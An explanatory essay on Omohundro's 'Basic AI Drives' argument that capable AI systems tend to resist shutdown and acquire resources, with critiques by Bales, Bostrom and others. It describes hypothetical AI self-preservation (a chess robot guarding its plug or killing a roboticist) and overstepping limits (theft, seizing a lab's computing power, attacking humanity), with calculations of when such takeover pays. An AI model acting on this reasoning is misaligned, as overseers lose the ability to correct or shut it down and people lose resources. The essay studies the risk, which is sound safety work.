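# Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and its argument that AI systems will seek resources

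## The two papers, the chess robot and the meaning of "drive"

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a ten-page paper, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals will share a set of tendencies, which he called drives, once they are capable enough. One of these is a tendency to acquire resources. He reasoned that more matter, energy, space and time would help a system do more of whatever it is for. A capable system will therefore seek these resources even if no programmer asked it to, and its goal may not include any respect for the people who already hold them. This became one of the founding arguments of AI safety, and many readers now know it as instrumental convergence, the name that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave to a closely related thesis in 2012.

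Omohundro came to the subject from physics and machine learning. Edge's profile *Steve Omohundro* lists degrees in physics and mathematics from Stanford, a doctorate in physics from Berkeley, and a computer science post at the University of Illinois. It also lists his work on two programming languages and on systems that learn to read lips and control robots. By 2007 he was running Self-Aware Systems, a company he had founded in Palo Alto, which was trying to build an AI that could improve its own design.

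Omohundro wanted to know whether the behaviour of self-improving systems could be predicted. In his talks that autumn, Omohundro (2007) defined a self-improving system as one that has models of its own program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it reasons with. It writes new code, monitors that code as it runs, and can change any part of itself. He told a Stanford audience that no such system existed yet, though he knew of at least five groups working towards one. The worry is that a person who understands today's version may understand nothing about its successor. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro asked whether such systems would still behave as intended "even after many generations of self-improvement". He argued that repeated rewriting makes them easier to predict, because it pushes systems of every design towards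 a single architecture, the rational agent of economic theory.

### From the Singularity Summit to AGI-08

Omohundro presented this answer on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on the future of AI that drew about a thousand people. He told the audience that he had written a paper with the full arguments and an appendix with the mathematics (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). He posted that paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, on 5 October. He gave two more talks, at Stanford on 24 October and at the Foresight Vision Weekend on 4 November.

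On 30 November, Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) to put the case "in as direct a way as possible". He revised both papers in January 2008. The printed version, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is on pages 483 to 492 of the proceedings of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). The conference met in Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. Below, "the 2007 paper" means the long one with the appendix, and "the 2008 paper" means the short one.

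The contents list of AGI-08 puts the short paper among nine workshop papers, separate from the main conference papers. Omohundro had ten minutes to present it. The workshop covered the social, ethical and futurological aspects of the field. Its organisers complained that earlier discussions of these topics had not always considered the technical details, and they wanted this one to start from the work that researchers had just presented.

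### The chess robot

The 2008 paper opens with a robot that has a seemingly harmless purpose, playing chess. Omohundro predicts that, unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for people's safety. He repeated these predictions at the workshop and, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), added that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

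The robot ranks possible futures by how many games it wins, and it wins none in a future where someone has switched it off. Preventing the shutdown therefore ranks above allowing it. A robot that can foresee the difference and act on it will prevent the shutdown, without any malice or hidden instruction. Omohundro (2016) reduced this argument to a single conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends, while adults in some of his audiences had stood up red in the face and screamed.

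Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained how the robot would come to seek resources in the same way. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it forms the subgoals of getting more of both. It could do so by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Its utility function doesn't penalize murder either, so if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist becomes another useful step. In his talk at the Summit, Omohundro had said that the same robot "wants to build a spaceship", because most of the universe's resources are in space. That conclusion depends on the robot planning over a very long time.

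The example assumes that the robot can represent itself as an object in the world, along with the people near it and the likely results of its actions. Omohundro restricted the claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems with some ability to model the future effects of their actions. The claim doesn't cover a chess program that only searches board positions, because being switched off is not among the outcomes it compares.

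### Utility, resources and "drive"

Omohundro took most of his vocabulary from economics. A *utility function* assigns each possible future a number for how desirable the agent finds it. For the chess robot, this might be the number of games it wins in that future. The agent's beliefs are represented separately, by a probability distribution over what is true and what its actions will lead to. Omohundro calls this distribution subjective because two agents may assign different probabilities to the same event.

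The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's probability for it. In symbols, for an action $a$ with possible outcomes $o$:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

A rational agent, in the economists' sense, calculates this figure for every available action and takes the action with the highest. It then observes the result and revises its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

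Suppose the robot would win 1,000 more games if it stayed on, and it estimates a 10% chance that someone will unplug it before the next game. Leaving the plug unguarded has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900. Guarding the plug removes the risk but takes time in which the robot could have won 20 games, so the expected utility is 980, and the robot chooses to guard it.

Winning games is the robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Guarding the plug is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because doing so helps it win games. All of Omohundro's drives are instrumental goals.

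Omohundro uses *resources* to mean four physical inputs that any computation or action uses up or occupies: space, time, matter and free energy. *Free energy* is the physicist's term for energy that can do useful work, which is plentiful in starlight and almost absent from the lukewarm air behind a computer. Money and computing power count as ways of controlling these four resources. Omohundro also defines irrationality in terms of them. He calls a flaw a vulnerability if it makes an agent spend resources for no benefit by its own standards.

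In the abstract of the 2008 paper, Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system can have such a tendency without feeling an urge. In psychology, a drive is an aroused state, such as hunger, that arises when the body is out of balance. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the difference with tax forms. A person who fills them in every year has a drive to do so in Omohundro's sense but not in the psychological sense. Bostrom later avoided the word because of its psychological connotations. Omohundro caused some of the confusion. He told the Summit audience that he had picked the word for its analogy with human drives, and in the talks he kept speaking of the pressure that systems would "feel".

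The words "unless explicitly counteracted" matter more than the word "drive" because they make this a claim about defaults. Omohundro holds that a capable AI will acquire resources if its designers give it a goal and do nothing to counteract the tendency, not that every capable AI will do so. A counterexample would be a capable system with an ordinary goal and no counteracting term that still showed no tendency to acquire anything. A well-behaved machine with respect for property written into its goals would not count.

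In the plug example, counteracting the drive means adding a term to the robot's utility function. If the term subtracts 200 from every future in which the robot interferes with its plug, the value of guarding the plug falls from 980 to 780. Leaving the plug alone is worth 900, so the robot now does that. But a penalty of 200 is too small if the chance of someone unplugging the robot rises to 50%, because leaving the plug alone is then worth only 500 and the robot goes back to guarding it.

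In his talks, Omohundro described punishment as a second remedy, besides better goals. At the Foresight meeting he said that systems will treat theft, fraud and bank robbery as excellent ways to get resources unless people build in property rights. But he said that even an agent with no moral sense will behave properly in a society that reliably punishes wrongdoing by more than the agent hopes to gain from it. Punishment can deter the agent without changing its goals, but someone must be strong enough to impose it. Omohundro thought ordinary humans would not be, so he expected that other AIs would have to do it.

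At the Summit, Omohundro suggested giving systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, but warned that they would always feel the pressure to get more. This warning fits badly with his own definitions, under which the utility function contains everything the agent cares about. If that function ranks modest use above heavy use, the agent has no separate desire for more resources. The more defensible worry is that the limit the designers wrote down may differ from the one they intended, and a capable system may find the difference.

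### Two lists of drives

The 2007 paper describes four drives. *Efficiency* is the tendency to get more from the same resources, through better algorithms, compressed data and eventually machinery built with atomic precision. *Self-preservation* leads a system to build defences, copy itself and model what rivals will do. Omohundro connected *resource acquisition* with competitive behaviour and "rapid physical expansion and imperialism". *Creativity* is the search for new concepts, theorems and devices. At the Summit he called creativity the most human of the four and thought music, love and poetry could arise from it, whereas he saw resource acquisition as the source of "most of the scary scenarios".

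In that talk, he derived all four from one comparison. Echoing an old joke that programmers are devices for converting pizza into code, he described a rational AI as a device for converting resources into expected utility. It can increase its output by wasting less, staying in operation, taking in more resources, or finding new ways to produce utility.

The 2008 list is longer and follows the order of an argument. A goal-seeking system will study and improve its own design, because a better design makes every later action more effective. It will clarify its goals, write them down as a utility function and act as close to economic rationality as it can. It will protect that function from modification, since a later version with different goals would work against the present ones. It will also protect the way it measures success. At the workshop, Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot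 whose goal is to maximize an internal count of its wins. That robot can raise the count without playing chess, while a robot whose goal refers to actual games would gain nothing by doing so. The system will also protect itself from harm. Finally, it will acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Acquisition has moved from third place to last, which it shares with efficiency, and creativity has dropped off the list. More importantly, self-improvement is now one of the drives, whereas the abstract of the 2007 paper describes it as the process that gives rise to them. This widens the claim to any goal-seeking system capable enough to try rewriting itself, rather than only systems that people design to do so. At the workshop, Omohundro called it hopeless to forbid such rewriting, since a system that could not edit its own code might build a second system to do the work, or run improved code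 on a new layer above the old one.

The exact number of drives matters little. Omohundro's lists differ, but all of them include acquisition. At Stanford he named only two drives, self-preservation and acquisition, and in 2013 he again had four groups, with self-improvement replacing creativity.

### The argument in outline

Without the robot, the argument about resources has five steps:

1. Self-improvement turns a goal-seeking system, whatever its original design, into an agent that acts at least approximately to maximise expected utility.
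2. For almost any utility function, an agent can reach a higher expected utility with more space, time, matter and free energy than with less.
3. Such a system will therefore seek resources, unless something in its goals or its circumstances explicitly counteracts the tendency.
4. A utility function that leaves out other people's interests gives the system no reason of its own to spare them. It will trade for what they hold where trading pays best, and take it where taking pays best.
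5. The system will therefore seek resources at others' expense where that pays, unless its goals forbid it.

Step 2 would apply to many agents that are far from perfect maximisers, since a poor planner can also use a second computer. Omohundro needs step 1 to extend his conclusion to neural networks, theorem provers and evolved programs without looking at how any of them works.

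## Why a self-improving system is expected to maximise utility

Economists had a theory of the rational agent long before Omohundro applied it to AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in 1944 for gambles with known odds, such as roulette. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended it to gambles such as horse races, where people have only their own estimates of the odds. Omohundro thought most real decisions were of the second kind, such as choosing between two freeways at a given time of day.

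These theories prove that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, acts as if it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales gives a standard list of four axioms in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). They apply to prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
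- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

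An agent can satisfy all four axioms, and so behave as if it maximises expected utility, without storing a utility function or calculating anything. Omohundro's further claim that a self-improving system will write its goals down as a utility function therefore needs a separate argument.

Omohundro also saw that he couldn't just assume the axioms, because an AI might come out of a messy evolutionary process and nobody could know in advance that its preferences would satisfy them. He told the Summit audience that it was much stronger to show that breaking the axioms harms the agent. He therefore rebuilt the theory around vulnerabilities, which are flaws that waste an agent's resources. His theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

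The proof is in the appendix of the 2007 paper. The mathematician Warren D. Smith summarised it in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (2008) and admired how few axioms it needs. He wrote that other derivations use a whole list of axioms, while Omohundro's has really only one, that the agent avoids being "ridiculously exploitable".

### Circular preferences and losing bets

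Omohundro illustrates the simplest vulnerability with a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose the driver starts in Palo Alto with 30 units of fuel, and each trip between cities uses 2. The driver always prefers the next city to the current one, so he keeps driving. Each full loop uses 6 units, so after five loops he is back in Palo Alto with an empty tank, having gained nothing.

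The driver wastes fuel even if no one else is involved. A second agent could also profit from the loop by charging a small fee for each move until the driver ran out of money. Smith points out that an agent with a utility function is safe from this. It pays only to move to something with a higher utility, and no series of such moves can return it to where it began.

Inconsistent beliefs can also make an agent lose money. Suppose an agent thinks that each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning. For either horse, the agent values a ticket that pays 10 if that horse wins at 6. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for 12, pays out 10 whichever horse wins, and keeps 2. Omohundro calls this a Dutch bet. The agent could have avoided it if its probabilities had added up to 100%.

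Smith's summary also covers agents that misprice gambles. Suppose an agent values a prize at 10 and a blank at 0, but will pay 6 for a coin toss between them. The bookmaker sells the toss for 6, then buys back the outcome for 10 or 0. The buyback costs 5 on average, so the bookmaker gains an average of 1 per toss and is almost certain to profit over many tosses.

This case is weaker than the horse race because the agent loses money only on average. People who insure their houses also lose money on average, which is consistent with expected utility theory because losing a house would hurt them far more than paying the premium does. The coin-toss argument therefore works only where each unit of money matters equally to the agent, as it roughly does when stakes are small. Smith noted that the whole argument seems to assume something like money, which agents will pay to reach states they prefer.

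### Evolution and self-improvement

When Omohundro was younger, a male bird saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours. It came back and did the same every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this flaw because it had never mattered before. Omohundro argued that if the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring and the behaviour would have disappeared.

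In his AGI-08 talk, Omohundro said that evolution and economic competition act only on flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. He said this explains human irrationality, since people reason well in situations that were common during their evolution and less well elsewhere. A self-improving system, however, could examine its own design, imagine situations it had never met, and repair a flaw before anything exploited it. For example, the driver with 30 units of fuel could foresee the empty tank while still in Palo Alto.

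Smith drew a different conclusion from the same theorem. He expected humans to be approximate utility maximisers already, because exploitable organisms had been dying out for four billion years. But his own examples are evidence against this. Some orchids resemble female wasps so closely that male wasps try to mate with them, and one vampire bat walks like a chick until a hen lets it feed on her blood. Selection has not removed these flaws even though other species exploit them. Such cases fit more easily with Omohundro's view that people are poor examples of the theory and AI systems will be better ones.

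The bird is an odd example of a vulnerability, however, because it had a false belief, not circular preferences. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would have behaved the same way if it had been certain that the reflection was a rival. Even an agent with no inconsistencies, which economists would call rational, can be wrong about the world.

Omohundro predicted that the system will remove its irrationalities, provided that doing so does not take too many resources. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he had explained how a system would make this tradeoff. Thinking about how to act uses resources, and at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. The same rule applies to repairs. If a flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 50 units, the expected loss is half a unit a year, so a repair that uses 3 units is worthwhile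 only if the system will run for more than six years.

Omohundro's own theory predicts that a system will stop short of perfect rationality. He later conceded this in his slides for Self-Aware Systems, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), writing that "Full rationality is too expensive". He describes real systems there as irrational, but not arbitrarily so, because something else shapes each of them for a purpose. Evolution shapes organisms to survive, economies shape corporations to make profits, and AI researchers shape AI systems.

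### Is every flaw worth removing?

How far a system stops short of maximising expected utility depends on how much its remaining flaws harm it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that an agent loses little from incoherent beliefs if it expects to meet no "savvy bookies" or refuses to bet. Leaving the beliefs alone may even benefit it, for instance by saving mental effort. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to maximise expected utility. The theorem shows that departures from the rule can be exploited, but not that a system will find them worth correcting.

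Bales examines the inference in most detail. He reconstructs an argument inspired by Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and rejects all three of its premises. The first is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. The third is that knowing an AI acts as if it maximised expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

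The first premise fails for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent will not accept any risk of a terrible outcome, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and also to avoid a risk of 0.01% or less. The agent gets a reduction in risk for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its preferences look strange. Bales thinks a capable AI could have such preferences, for example if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. This is a limited problem for the argument, because mathematicians have models of rational choice that don't require continuity, though those models may constrain behaviour less.

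His case against the second premise is more serious. A flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, which requires an adversary who knows about the flaw, wants to use it and has the means. Consistent preferences offer little protection, since real exploitation mostly relies on threats, fraud or better information. Working on consistency also leaves an agent less time for other things, such as learning how financial markets work. And calculating expected utilities exactly is computationally intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail.

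The example of company boards supports his doubts. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is the same loop as the driver's, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards still decide by majority vote. Presumably the loops rarely do them much harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

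Bales's most interesting objection concerns repairs that change preferences. Suppose the driver builds a successor that prefers Berkeley to Palo Alto and is otherwise the same. The successor's preferences no longer form a loop, but it will use fuel to be in Berkeley instead of Palo Alto, even though its builder prefers Palo Alto. Two of Omohundro's drives therefore conflict, because becoming rational may require a system to change its preferences, while the drive to protect its goals gives it a reason to keep them.

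The third premise fails, according to Bales, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back may have wanted a banana, then a carrot, then an apple, rather than been cheated. Similarly, Omohundro's driver might be a tourist who enjoys seeing the three cities in turn. To identify a vulnerability, an observer has to know what the agent values as well as how it behaves.

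Bales concludes that the strong form of the argument fails, but he accepts a weaker one. He argues that the possibility of exploitation puts some pressure on AI systems to approximate expected utility maximisers. This pressure is strongest in situations that the systems are likely to encounter and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

Omohundro's best reply is that his argument needs little more than this. He told his Stanford audience that self-improving systems would try to come "as close as possible" to rational agents, which already allows for limited computing power. Much of the waste he had in mind would also occur without an adversary. The driver with circular preferences burns fuel even if nobody exploits him. Bales grants that an agent can lose out this way, but replies that it only has reason to fix the flaws likely to arise naturally. But those are the flaws that matter most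 for predicting ordinary behaviour. Bales also leaves open whether AI systems face more exploitation than people do, since an adversary might obtain their source code.

The reply can also deal with the problem of the successor. The driver can keep its preferences between cities and still compare whole trips. Five loops end in Palo Alto with an empty tank, while staying put leaves it there with a full one. If it prefers the full tank, it has a reason to stay. This supports a modest version of the premise, that a capable system will plan fairly consistently when inconsistency would make it lose something it cares about, but it does not establish that all such systems converge on a single architecture.

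### What the premise assumes about resources

The driver has a reason to stop circling only if it values the fuel. Omohundro defines a vulnerability as a waste of resources, so his argument for rationality already assumes that resources are worth having. In his Summit talk, he first said that more resources help with almost any goal, and then defined vulnerabilities. Another Self-Aware Systems slide deck, *Minds Making Minds* (2011), lists "Agents who want to destroy their resources". Such an agent would benefit from driving in circles because doing so uses up fuel.

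The circularity doesn't make the reasoning worthless, since resources are plainly useful for many goals. But the premise about rationality is not independent evidence that AI systems will value resources. Anyone who doubts that a particular system has a use for more matter and energy can doubt, for the same reason, that it will remove its vulnerabilities.

Maximising expected utility also does not imply wanting more resources. Suppose a machine's utility is 100 minus the units of fuel left in its tank. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and no set of bets it would accept guarantees it a loss, yet it will turn down free fuel. *Design Principles for Safe AGI* nevertheless lists as a theorem that rational systems will seek more resources. This can be true only with a further assumption about what the systems want. Bales suggests one possible assumption, that advanced AI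 will have goals that extend over long times and large areas and are hard to satisfy.

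## Why more resources serve almost any goal, and when they do not

Omohundro's second premise is that an agent can do better by its own standards with more space, time, matter and free energy than with less. He bases this on physics, since every calculation, movement or piece of construction uses some of these resources. In a talk at Stanford, he gave the example of a computer program, which can use more memory to store answers that it would otherwise have to calculate again. At the extreme, a table of answers can replace the whole calculation. He told the audience that more space "never hurts", although each addition usually helps less than the one before.

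It never hurts because the program can leave the extra space empty. The same reasoning applies to any agent that picks the best of its available plans. Let $A$ be the set of plans it can carry out now, and $B$ the set it could carry out with more resources. Every plan in $A$ is also in $B$, so

$$\max_{b \in B} EU(b) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} EU(a)$$

The best plan in the larger set cannot be worse than the best plan in the smaller one. It is better only if some new plan beats all the old ones.

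This argument depends on two conditions. First, having a resource it doesn't use must not leave the agent worse off, as it would if the agent had to store the resource, guard it or deal with the thieves it attracts. Second, the agent's utility must not depend directly on how much it holds. The machine that turns down free fuel because it values an empty tank violates this condition. The inequality also leaves out what the agent has to give up or risk to get the resource.

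### How much to acquire, and when

Omohundro had a rule for dividing resources between competing uses, which he called the resource balance principle. Suppose two programs share a fixed amount of memory $S$, and the aim is to make their total running time as short as possible. The first program gets $s$ and runs in time $T_1(s)$, while the second gets the rest and runs in time $T_2(S-s)$. At the best split,

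$$T_1'(s) = T_2'(S-s)$$

Memory is best divided between two programs when a little more would speed up either one by the same amount. If an extra megabyte would save the first program three seconds, and losing one would slow the second by only one second, moving a megabyte from the second to the first saves two seconds overall. Further moves help until the two figures are equal. This rule assumes diminishing returns. If each extra megabyte saved more time than the last, it would be best to give all the memory to one program.

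Omohundro applied the principle to the sizes of the heart and lungs, and to what a system should remember. It should store in full a lesson about tigers that might save its life, but it can compress less useful memories and forget an event that will never recur.

The principle also limits how much a system should acquire. A chess robot that spends all its time collecting processors never plays chess, so it should stop when another hour of collecting would add fewer wins than another hour of playing.

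For a system that expects to run for a long time, that point may be far off. Omohundro gave two reasons for acquiring resources early: the system can use them for longer, and it can stop others from getting them first. For the same reasons, he expected systems to try to reach each region of space before anyone else.

Bostrom added that expansion should take fewer resources as technology improves. A system that could build a von Neumann probe, a spaceship that makes copies of itself from the material it finds, would need only one successful launch to colonise much of the universe. He argued that even an agent that discounts the future at a fixed rate per year would keep expanding, because it would discount what it spends on a probe launched in 100 million years as well as what that probe collects. But a very impatient agent might never launch the first probe, because it would have to spend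 the resources now and wait through a long voyage for any return.

### Wanting resources and taking them

None of this requires an agent to take anything from others. Omohundro concluded that an agent would do so by considering what its utility function leaves out. He warned that if a computer architect designed a system only to maximise its performance, the system would ignore externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on others. He later listed the ways a system might get what others hold as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A system whose utility function counts only chess wins would compare these methods only by how many games each would let it win.

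The comparison can come out either way. Suppose a robot has to win one game of chess, and with $R$ units of computing power its chance of winning is $R/(R+10)$. It has 40 units, so its chance is 0.80. A nearby laboratory owns another 50, which would raise the chance to 0.90. If the robot seizes them, there is a probability $p$ that people will shut it down before the game, in which case it can't win. Seizing them pays only if

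$$(1-p) \times 0.90 > 0.80$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 11%. The limit depends on how much the robot already has:

| Units now | Chance of winning | Chance with 50 more units | Seizing pays if the risk of shutdown is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 42% |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 3.6% |
| 990 | 0.99 | 0.9905 | 0.05% |

The robot does better with more computing power in every row, so it always wants more. Whether it takes more depends on the risk and the alternatives. A robot that already has a lot of computing power has much less reason to gamble than one that has little. Suppose the robot with 40 units could rent the laboratory's 50 by spending 10 of its own on work for the laboratory. That would give it 80 units for chess and a 0.89 chance of winning, and theft would give it a better chance than renting only if the risk were below 1.2%.

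Omohundro's remedies change different parts of this calculation. A goal with a built-in limit, such as reaching a 0.80 chance of winning, removes the gain from the extra units. A goal that includes respect for property makes theft count against the plan even if nobody is watching. Law enforcement raises the risk of shutdown. Omohundro suggested that a criminal system might agree to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid prison.

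Omohundro also expected AI systems to want property rights for their own protection. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, develop this idea, arguing that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, as corporations can, so that an AI would have something to lose by attacking.

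Omohundro's most unusual remedy is "energy encryption", which a weak system could use against a strong one. The weak system scrambles ordered energy, such as starlight, so that only its own key can unscramble it. If the strong system seizes the energy, the weak one destroys the key and the energy becomes useless, so the strong system would do better to trade. In the chess example, the robot would seize 50 units that it could not use. But this defence protects only energy, so it would do little against an attacker that wanted the weak system's space or matter. It also works only if the attacker believes that the weak system will destroy the key in time.

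### The 2016 theorems

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the argument mathematically. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values all its possible states equally.

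In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that is indifferent to a region where people live still won't leave them alone if the region contains a "cheap lunch". This is their term for a series of actions that may need resources to start but eventually recovers them and produces more. Their example is building solar panels.

Theorem 2 says that if an agent can use the resources from a cheap lunch to achieve more elsewhere than it could without outside resources, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region it doesn't care about. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. The agent will still extract resources from the region if the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference that the region's state can make to its utility.

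Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, which can be 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose an agent gains utility by changing zeros into ones. It has four zeros, and there are four more bits in a region it ignores. If it spares that region, it has to burn two of its own zeros to change the other two into ones, for a utility of 2. If it burns the four ignored bits, it can change all four zeros into ones and reach 4. Now suppose the agent also gets a bonus of 1.5 if the ignored region survives intact. Sparing the region is then worth 3.5, which is still less than 4, so the agent burns it. With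 a bonus of 3, sparing the region is worth 5, so the agent leaves it alone.

That bonus rewards the agent for leaving the region as it was. In the original model, an agent that cares about a region wants ones there too, so it burns bits or sets them to 1 until at most one zero is left. If the inhabitants valued the pattern 0101, they would lose it whether or not the agent cared about their region.

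The result also depends on the agent having something left to improve. If the four bits elsewhere were already ones, the agent would start with its maximum utility of 4 and gain nothing by burning the ignored region. Sparing the region and burning it would both be optimal, because the model attaches no penalty to burning.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take both the asteroids and the Earth. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. They think this is unlikely, since an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

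They admit that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful because it makes the conditions explicit. But it assumes an agent that is "more or less omniscient" and always finds the best strategy, so it can't predict when a system with limited knowledge and computing power would start to behave this way. The agent also is not part of its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent, and it can deal with other agents only if it can predict how they will respond. The model has no counterpart to the chess robot's 11% limit, because its agent always knows whether it will get away with a theft.

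### Modest goals

One reply to the objection that many goals need only a few resources is that an AI could use more to check its work. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but an agent that maximises expected utility will continue as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

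He makes the same argument about an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could use distant resources to build stronger defences, or to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet. As long as additional resources become easier to acquire as their value falls, the agent need never stop acquiring them.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* extends this argument to systems with many goals. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but their wish to improve the world is not, so their preferences as a whole are never fully satisfied. An AI with many goals would likewise never be fully satisfied if it could always advance just one of them a little further. Even an AI that only wanted to keep one car red could use energy to check the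 colour and stop anyone from painting it blue.

These arguments work best when acquiring resources carries almost no risk. Suppose the paperclip AI is 99.99% sure that it has succeeded, and more computers would make it 99.999% sure. Seizing them is worthwhile only if the chance of provoking people into destroying the paperclips is below about 1 in 11,000. The AI would therefore leave the computers alone if it faced any serious opposition, but might take them if it faced none, even though it would gain almost nothing.

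Bostrom's claim about unlimited acquisition applies to what he calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals. He exempts several other cases. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient ways to gather resources or turn them into something useful, or for one whose competitors are about as powerful as it is. An agent that starts late may find that others have already claimed everything within reach. Bostrom adds that nobody fully understands how an agent should act if it suspects that other superintelligent agents exist. These exceptions cover every AI system that has to operate among people who can stop it.

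### Trade and cooperation

Trade also helps with almost any goal. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would have to become ethical, because cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too. J. Storrs Hall had made a related argument in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, based on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving him the typing, because it frees her for legal work.

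Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent will trade only while trade brings in more resources than force. They think Waser is right about a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But if a machine could cover the Earth with robotic laboratories and nobody could stop it, it would do so if that brought in more resources than trade. The reply identifies a gap in the argument from comparative advantage, which proves that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than taking the other party's land and using it for something else.

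Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, tries to fill this gap. He models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. If they can punish theft, and would lose more by ignoring it than by punishing it, the machine buys the zinc. He then weakens the humans' position step by step:

- If they cannot punish the machine but can move to a rival one, it limits what it takes so that they don't leave.
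- If they cannot leave, a patient machine still takes only part of their output, because taking everything would leave less to take later.
- If the machine has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to survive on. It cannot steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the machine, they cannot leave, and the machine is short-sighted. His argument assumes that human work is the best use of the resources humans occupy. A ruler who needs taxes has a reason to keep his subjects productive, but a machine that could get more zinc with robots than with human miners would lose nothing by driving the miners out, however patient it was.

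### An AI that might lose

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, looked at AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict, and it also has less reason to start one. It has to compare what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from attacking, including the possibility of defeat. If $q$ is its chance of winning, attacking pays only if

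$$q\,U(\text{victory}) + (1-q)\,U(\text{defeat}) > U(\text{cooperation})$$

The chess robot with 40 units already has an 80% chance of winning its game. Even if defeating humanity gave it unlimited computing power and made it certain to win the game, it would attack only if its chance of defeating humanity was above 80%. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would accept far worse odds if doubling its resources always doubled the number of paperclips it could make.

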